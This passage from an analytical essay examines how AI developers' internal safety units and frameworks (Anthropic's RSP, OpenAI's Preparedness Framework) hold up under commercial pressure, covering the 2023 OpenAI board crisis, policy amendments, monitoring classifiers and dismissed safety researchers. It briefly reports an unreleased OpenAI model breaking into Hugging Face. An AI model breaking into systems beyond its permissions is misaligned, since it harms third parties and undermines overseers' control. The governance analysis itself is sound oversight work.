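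Reputation might deter an override even if there is no other penalty. Suppose the developer faces the same choice with every new model, and outsiders never trust it again after an override. Let d be the weight it gives to the next period relative to the current one, so that with d = 0.9 a gain of 10 next time is worth 9 today. Keeping the promise forever is worth 8/(1 − d). Breaking it brings 14 now and 6 in each later period. The developer therefore keeps its promise if

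8/(1 − d) ≥ 14 + 6d/(1 − d),

which works out as d ≥ 0.75.

Now suppose one model would bring a one-off gain of 60 instead of 6, and later choices return to their usual size. Breaking the promise then brings 68 at once, so d has to be at least 60/62, or about 0.97.

| One-off gain from launching | Override cost needed without reputation | Weight on the future needed with reputation alone |
|---|---|---|
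| 6 | More than 6 | 0.75 |
| 20 | More than 20 | 0.91 |
| 60 | More than 60 | 0.97 |

The weight d also reflects the chance that there will be a next period. A perfectly patient developer that sees a 5% risk of going out of business before its next model has a d of 0.95. That is well above what the ordinary launch requires but too low for the large one. If its managers believe that a single model could decide the race, d may be much lower.

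An arrangement that holds when stakes are small can fail when they are large, even if nobody's character or beliefs have changed. If executives respected the safety unit in ten modest launches, that is weak evidence that they will do so in an eleventh worth ten times as much. This is a particular problem for AI developers because their most dangerous models are likely to be among their most capable, and so among their most valuable.

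However, if an override also caused the developer 50 in reputational and other losses, the weight it would need for the large launch would fall from 0.97 to 0.83.

### OpenAI in November 2023

The best-known test of such an arrangement took place at OpenAI, before its 2025 restructuring. A nonprofit controlled the business. Its directors chose their own successors, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. A majority of them could dismiss the chief executive. Investors had no vote, and OpenAI advised them to view their investment in the spirit of a donation. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion without getting a board seat.

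On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed Greg Brockman as chair. The four were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft heard about the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

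Investors spent Saturday pressing for Altman's return, and on Sunday he went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate it, but the talks failed. The board had made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, but she supported Altman, and that night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at the company.

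By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever also signed it and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board made up of D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. The other three directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. In return, Altman accepted an investigation and stayed off the board until March 2024.

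Altman's supporters had no legal means of reversing the board's decision, but they won by making it too damaging for the board to stand by it. Many employees held equity, and investors were about to buy some of it at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Without Altman, that sale was in doubt. Microsoft offered to match the pay of anyone who left, so employees risked little by threatening to quit. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology, so much of the work could have continued elsewhere, while the directors stood to lose nearly the whole company.

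In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority without real authority. In their model, real authority comes from having information, which the directors complained they lacked. But Altman's side seems to have prevailed because the staff could leave together.

Toner and McCauley concluded that the structure had failed. In a 2024 essay in *The Economist*, they argued that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives and called for government regulation. Others think the structure was sound but the directors used it badly. The directors had not prepared Microsoft or the staff, had no successor who would support them, and gave almost no public explanation.

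The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary of its findings, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. The summary attributes the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

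The directors' complaints did involve safety, however. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times. *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, reports that he told the board that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. When Toner asked for the documents, she found that it had approved only one.

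More evidence came from Sutskever's October 2025 deposition in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit, which went to trial in 2026. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. He then sent the outside directors a 52-page memo as a disappearing email, because he feared that Altman would otherwise suppress the complaints. Much of the memo's evidence came from Murati. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He also said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

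This testimony supports the view that the board acted badly, but it also explains some of the bad tactics. Directors who expect the chief executive to rally staff and investors have a reason to act in secret, but secrecy leaves them without allies when the news breaks. A more experienced board might have kept more of the staff by publishing its evidence, but it would still have faced employees who were expecting a large equity sale and a partner ready to hire them all. Under the company's structure, the directors could respond only by letting the company collapse, which most of them were unwilling to do.

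The case is weaker evidence of what would happen in a dispute over a particular model. The directors weren't enforcing a written threshold and had no failed test to show anyone. Employees who rejected an unexplained dismissal might have reacted differently to a finding that the next model could help someone build a biological weapon. Toner has said that staff believed the only alternative to Altman's return was the company's destruction, and that some feared retaliation if they opposed him. Their signatures therefore don't show how many thought the board was wrong.

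### What makes an override expensive

Outsiders can punish an override only if they know about it. In the example, if they notice only half of overrides, the weight the developer must place on the future to keep its commitment rises from 0.75 to about 0.86. A company could promise to publish every override within a few days, along with the safety unit's reasons. It could also break that promise, so the unit's members would need permission to speak publicly, and preferably a contract that protected their pay if they did.

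Contracts with outsiders get around the problem of forbearance, because a court that would ignore a dispute between two departments will hear a customer's claim for a refund. A hospital group, for example, could insist on the right to cancel its contract and recover its fees if the developer releases a model without certification. The developer might be able to pay one customer to waive the clause, but getting waivers from several hundred would be slow, expensive and hard to keep secret. The refunds would have to be large, though, since a developer that stood to gain 60 from a launch would still go ahead if it had to refund only 6.

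Legal duties can further deter a company from taking the decision back if someone outside management can enforce them. A duty that only shareholders can enforce may do little when they want the launch as much as the managers do. A fixed fine deters a company less as its revenue grows. California's maximum of $1 million per violation might deter a small developer, but it is trivial next to the revenue from a leading model. Managers might take personal liability or a court order stopping the release more seriously, because higher revenue doesn't weaken either deterrent.

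Employees make it harder for a company to override its safety unit if they would quit in protest. Their threat is believable because skilled researchers are hard to replace and rivals would probably hire them quickly. At OpenAI, the same threat worked against the board. Which side employees take probably depends partly on what shares they own and when they can sell them. People who expect a large payout after the next release have a reason to oppose anyone who delays it, even if they joined the company because of its safety promises. A developer could weaken that incentive by letting employees sell shares on fixed dates that don't depend on its launches.

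## The rules a safety unit applies, and who can change them

Managers who cannot overrule a safety unit may still be able to rewrite its rules. If they can do so shortly before a launch, the unit may have to clear a model it would have blocked a month earlier. So how far a safety framework constrains a developer depends on the procedure for amending it as well as on its text.

### What rules add, and where they fail

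Outsiders can check a decision against a written threshold more easily than against a safety unit's judgement. The threshold also protects the unit's members, since an officer who refuses a launch can point to a rule the chief executive approved instead of defending a personal opinion.

In August 2025, xAI published one of the clearest rules in any safety framework, which was that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a group that tracks developers' safety promises. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. The rule did not stop the release, but because it set a number, anyone could see that xAI had made an exception.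 xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time. That may be a coincidence, but a simple limit also gives developers a figure to aim for.

Rules can also go out of date. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required a round of tests every three months and specified some of the methods. In October 2024 the company admitted to several small lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page. For instance, it had finished one round three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

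Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had pushed teams to test often instead of improving their tests. It also stopped specifying the tests in advance and asked staff to make an affirmative case that a model was well short of a threshold, since a fixed list could miss new risks or be stricter than necessary. These reasons are sensible, but an affirmative case is harder for an outsider to check than a three-month deadline, because checking it requires expertise and a good deal of inside information.

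### From threshold to permission

Most frameworks move from a threshold to a test, a required safeguard, a finding and then a permitted step. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Staff test whether a model can provide such help. The required safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who can be exempted from the filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model.

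Anthropic's internal experts draft a report on the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and, on that basis, whether development or deployment can go ahead.

Commercial pressure can affect any of these steps. The word "significantly" and the choice of tests both leave room for argument. Developers and outsiders can also disagree about whether there is a new model to test. Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that it had run further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released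 Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model.

Commercial pressure is probably greatest on the finding of whether a system has the relevant capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Declaring that they had them could have forced a very expensive slowdown. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. But the more a finding costs the business, the more it matters who makes it. A developer that writes strict rules and leaves the finding to its commercial managers may end up with less honest findings than one with lenient rules.

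### Anthropic's pausing commitment

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models improve faster than its safeguards, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

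Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise always had an exception. In the original version, it covered extreme emergencies, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version widened it, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund say that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

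Anthropic had already dropped a smaller promise, made in 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It dropped the promise in March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels, and two months later released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. About a week before that release, it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come from users who got past its filters. It may be right, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether it changed the standard for technical reasons or for convenience.

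Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* raised the question of what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. A spokesperson objected that Anthropic could not simply update the policy at any time, because it had a defined process for amendments.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) removed the general commitment to pause and separated what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic did not lower any of the safeguards it already had. It also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that are explicitly not "hard commitments", and a regular Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models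 justify their risks.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, with an exception for rivals that lack equivalent safeguards | Delay only in certain competitive situations | Same, but Anthropic states that it may also choose to pause |
| Next threshold for automating AI research | A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of AI, or models that could replace all research staff |
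| Security against theft by states | Promised for more dangerous models | Recommended for the whole industry | Same |
| Reporting | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Report every three to six months | Same |

### Whether pausing alone can backfire

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the world could become more dangerous than if nobody had paused. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

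The argument works only if rivals would carry on regardless and if the developer's staying at the frontier does more good than its models do harm. Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real, but they doubt that rivals and governments would ignore a pause. They argue that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act. A Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable but announces the launch anyway won't have the same effect. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

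Even so, Williams and Freund came to accept the change after first reacting negatively. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they concluded that it was better for the company to admit this. If it had kept the promise and later used the exception, it would have had an incentive to claim that its model added little to the existing danger.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz also credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance. But he argues that it broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and that this will make it harder for developers and governments to trust each other later. He regards the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer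 at the advocacy group Encode. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed costly choices the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model and aggressively filtering out biological content.

Those choices are evidence that Anthropic's managers care about safety, but weaker evidence of what they will do when restraint costs far more. The collective-action argument may well be right. But a developer that simply wanted to keep selling would make the same argument, and would make it just when a promise to pause was about to become expensive.

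One way to limit this problem is to put the burden of proof on the developer that wants to proceed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and needed a reason to relax them. Version 3.0 reversed this. In the latest text, Anthropic promises to delay if it has, or will very soon have, a model past the research threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind. It also promises to delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals, as it often will be.

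The new policy is stricter in one respect. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. For other reports, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the board and the Trust find out afterwards. This gives people outside management a say in the cases where the temptation to proceed is probably strongest. However, the company's staff write the report, so they can avoid this step by arguing that the risk is low in absolute terms. Williams and Freund suggest a simpler rule, requiring board approval for any model above a certain capability.

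### Who amends Anthropic's policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust, so the board must hear the Trust's view but does not need its consent. The text is better protected than an ordinary company policy because management cannot change it alone.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy and approves decisions under it. An officer who finds a rule awkward can therefore settle its meaning or help to rewrite it. Anthropic must publish a new version of the policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it can announce and apply a change on the same day. Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year delay for new monetary rules. Two years would be far too long in AI, but Anthropic could promise to apply amendments only to models it has not yet begun to test. That would stop it from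 changing the rules for a model whose results it has already seen.

The threshold for automated AI research shows how much amendments can matter. Anthropic added it in October 2024 and has revised it four times since. On 10 February 2026 it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level of an entry-level researcher, but warned that ruling this out was getting harder and "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one. It also dropped the old threshold's requirement for a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level.

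In later versions, Anthropic tried to define the new threshold more exactly. In version 3.4, doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows 9-fold, so doubling the rate means growing 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold. The doubling has to be plausibly due to AI, and the trend has to look likely to accelerate further. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met if AI only kept progress steady while other sources of progress ran out. Anthropic describes the threshold as difficult to define, and these details seem meant to solve a real problem.

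On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

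This finding counts against the most cynical view of the amendments, since a company that only wanted to avoid crossing its threshold could have kept quiet or moved the threshold again. It also fits Karnofsky's argument that developers will be more candid when a finding has milder consequences for them. At this threshold, the 2026 policy requires work on security, monitoring and alignment, but not a general pause. It also requires an external review if a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out important information, and the Trust can request a review too. On a literal reading, the automatic review may not apply yet, because Anthropic had not found that any particular released model had crossed the threshold. The company is considering another update to the policy to keep humans in control of developing new models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI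 self-improvement threshold*.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. Rating a model required judgement, but the framework was clear about what OpenAI could do at each rating.

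The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has only two capability levels, High and Critical, and tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and left it to other policies. A model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI's leadership decides which safeguards are sufficient, so the strictness of these requirements depends largely on its judgment.

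The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Strict safeguards are the default, as in Anthropic's older policy. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met most of these conditions, but outsiders can see whether it has announced the change.

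### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. Critics argued that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model itself pursuing harmful aims. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

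In its defence, OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal over a long period without supervision. On this reading, the safeguards depended on a capability that OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the text was not ambiguous.

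OpenAI may have been sincere about what it meant, since people who draft rules often discover what they left out only when a new case arises. But courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, partly because that party could have written it more clearly. Here OpenAI both wrote the rule and decided what it meant, and it chose the reading that allowed it to launch. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model ships.

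A safety unit with its own authority to interpret the framework could have ruled that the safeguards applied until OpenAI amended the text. That would have protected the rule while still allowing OpenAI to correct it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI still had not updated the framework by September 2026, seven months after the release.

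### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on its next model, Astra, because tests suggested that it might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. The pause is some of the best evidence that a company's own threshold can interrupt its work. On 18 August, the company announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. It was responding to the Astra result and to an incident in which one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

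*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's new monitoring, in which automated classifiers check every token (a word or part of a word) that a model processes. The classifiers are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and running them adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI made this monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its most capable models. It also paused such training for about two weeks, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that its largest planned run was still on hold.

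Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to specify safeguards for Critical models before it had such a model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. This meant that, with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had not yet updated the framework, though it described stronger safeguards for Astra. Not For Private Gain objected that the company was improvising safeguards "at the moment of need" and reported that OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

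OpenAI has since released Astra, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published the new framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for each stage from research to release and determinations that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review. The 2025 framework makes the group responsible for assessing thresholds and safeguards, so the group's role would shrink if the new framework adopted the November wording.

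### How the law affects the rules

California's transparency law, SB 53, fines large developers for breaking their published frameworks and also sets rules for changing them. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out the framework, but it does not have to make its safety unit independent. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. Some critics claimed that OpenAI broke the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI disputed this.

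The fines also give developers a reason to promise less. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI did something similar in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. According to its comparison, the new framework lacks the rule that OpenAI must stop developing a model that reaches Critical capability, and doesn't make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. The new framework says OpenAI "may" seek outside input, whereas the older one provides for work with outside evaluators.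 The new framework also mostly covers models released to the public, not those OpenAI uses internally.

OpenAI partly answers the critics by saying that the Preparedness Framework remains its main rulebook. The stricter rules still exist, and OpenAI followed one of them when it paused work on Astra. Requiring developers to risk a fine for every ambitious goal would be hard to defend, because most would then publish fewer goals. But a document works as a commitment device only if the developer loses something by breaking it. If the critics' comparison is right, OpenAI would lose the least by breaking the rules that would constrain it most.

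The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) goes further on internal governance. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assign responsibility for managing serious risks at every level of the company, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code presumes an arrangement to be adequate if a board committee or another suitable independent body oversees risk management, and a senior executive supports and monitors it. That executive must not also be responsible for core activities that could create the risk, such as research and product development.

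This comes close to structural separation, but only for the monitoring role. The executive can still report to a chief executive who wants the launch, and the Code gives that executive no veto. It mentions the independence of risk assessment staff only as one example of a healthy risk culture. Developers can also show in other ways that they have assigned responsibility properly. Meta declined to sign the Code.

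Both laws let developers write most of their own safety rules. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, considers this a strength of SB 53, because the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to know the best rules. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write technical standards, but points to accounting, where the Financial Accounting Standards Board sets the rules for American companies under the supervision of a federal regulator. She argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its own compliance framework would probably pass the company, because the document is easy to comply with. A developer could still argue about the meaning of standards written by an outside body, but it could not amend them before a launch.

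## Control over the unit's staff, budget and survival

If the chief executive picks the people who judge whether a model meets a safety rule, sets their pay and can move them to other work, those people have reasons to pass the model, even if the chief executive never asks them to change a finding. For example, an assessor who hopes to be reappointed next month may be more lenient with a doubtful model.

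### Caputo's proposal

When Caputo made his proposal in 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness team tested models and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to pass a case to the company's leaders and the board. The board could overrule the leaders, but it got its information from the team and the group, and the chief executive chose the group's members. If the team found a risk and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board therefore relied on people the chief executive controlled to help it oversee the chief executive. The group's members also rotated every year, which left the group little time to build experience.

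Caputo's remedies borrow from US independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The board would have to ratify appointments, where previously it had only given its opinion. Members would be protected from removal. OpenAI would set aside a fund for their work that did not depend on the company's growth, so that they could stand up to the chief executive without risking their livelihoods. Caputo wanted these protections for staff inside the company in addition to a safety committee on the board, because he thought oversight committees working only at board level had proved ineffective.

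He concedes that protected safety teams would slow the company's decisions and use money that could otherwise go towards delivering the benefits of AI. He also notes that US law has been turning against independent agencies for much the same reasons. He answers that a president who overrides an agency is still supposed to serve the public, whereas a company's profit motive can conflict directly with the public good. He would still prefer government regulation to internal bodies, and he accepts that such bodies might not be enough in a crisis like the one in November 2023.

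The proposal depends heavily on the board. Requiring the directors to ratify an appointment adds little if they usually approve whomever the chief executive suggests, and they could later vote to remove the protections.

### Appointment

A chief executive can shape a safety unit's findings just by choosing its members. Experts sincerely disagree about how dangerous current models are, so the chief executive can appoint qualified people who already think the risks are manageable. No one then needs to pressure them, and outsiders will struggle to show that anything is wrong.

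OpenAI has not adopted Caputo's remedy. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework lets "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, appoint the Safety Advisory Group's members. The framework does not mention consulting the board about appointments. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group, so a chief executive who picked a sympathetic chair would not need the support of most members. Members serve for one year and leadership may reappoint them, so it can remove a difficult member by letting the term expire.

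The framework also allows leadership to make decisions without the group's participation and states that the group cannot "filibuster". In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still referred readers to these provisions for details on how the company governs releases. They remain the rules on record until OpenAI publishes its rewrite.

The framework does not list the group's members, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them also run products. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group, which OpenAI had just put in charge of all its safety governance. Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

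Longer terms would help, especially if members could not be reappointed. A rule that someone other than the chief executive nominates candidates would also help. If the board made the nominations itself, it could look for people who disagree with management, rather than only ratifying or rejecting the names it is given.

Anthropic gives one person more power than OpenAI gives its whole advisory group. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves risk reports jointly with the chief executive, which looks close to a veto. The officer also reviews major contracts and handles reports of violations.

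The policy describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff". Its governance rules do not specify who appoints the officer, how long the appointment lasts or who can end it. If the chief executive could replace the officer, the officer's refusal would be a weak check.

Both known Responsible Scaling Officers have been co-founders with senior technical jobs. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in 2024 from Sam McCandlish, who remained chief technology officer, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. A co-founder is probably harder to dismiss than an ordinary employee and has more standing to argue with the chief executive. But a co-founder presumably has a large stake in the company, and a chief science officer helps build the models that the Responsible Scaling Officer has to judge.

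Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports are stricter than those for its Responsible Scaling Officer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers, and neither the reviewers nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company could require the Trust's approval for the Responsible Scaling Officer without much difficulty, but applying the financial-interest rule would exclude every co-founder from the role.

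### Removal

Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason unless a contract limits this. A safety officer's contract could require a written reason, a hearing and the board's consent. If the company broke the contract, a court would probably award the officer money rather than reinstate them. Three years' pay at $1 million a year would be $3 million, which a developer could easily afford if the officer was blocking the release of a leading model. The contract would protect the officer mainly because a hearing causes delay and publicity.

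Such a contract would also have to settle who decides whether a reason is good enough. For example, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni about a week before 8 October 2026, when they published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, while METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Wang co-led a programme on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

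In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. The only reason he received was how he had communicated with METR, and he got no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations.

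*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, answers several accusations. The three deny leaking a story to The Information, a technology news site, about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and argue that the story damaged their own work. They say Balesni coordinated with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They also say Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to end it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

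OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and had uncovered a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it forgave mistakes made in good faith. It repeated its commitment to bring in outside assessors, which the researchers feared it would abandon. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that the company gave no more specific reason for the dismissals.

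The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI may be holding back details to protect confidential information or the researchers' privacy, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. But Korbak and colleagues write that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, some of the rules may have been less clear at the time than OpenAI's statement suggests.

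A contract that allowed dismissal only for good cause might not have saved the researchers' jobs, because mishandling sensitive information would normally count as good cause. Its main benefit would have been letting someone outside management see the evidence and hear their side before the dismissals took effect. That would also have protected OpenAI if its account is correct, because colleagues would have had more reason to believe that account.

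None of the three appears to have had the power to block a release, so this did not override a safety finding. It may still affect future findings, because remaining staff will draw their own conclusions about what is safe to say. OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on that team, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked.

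### Pay and equity

Owning company shares can influence safety staff's decisions even if their jobs are secure. An officer with $5 million in shares loses $100,000 if refusing a launch lowers the share price by 2%. Shares also give the officer a reason to prevent a disaster, but only to the extent that it would hurt the company.

The board could pay members of the safety unit in cash and ban bonuses tied to launches or revenue. This would be expensive, because AI companies pay senior researchers largely in shares, and good candidates would want a higher salary to replace them. A cheaper option is to let members keep their shares but have an outside manager sell them on a fixed schedule. Neither option helps much if a member hopes to move to a better-paid job in the research division, but promising members several years' pay after they leave the unit might help.

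Equity can also discourage people from speaking out after they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Later that year, after public criticism, OpenAI released former employees from non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising a company. Anthropic promises not to use such agreements in ways that would stop people from raising safety concerns.

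### Budget and computing power

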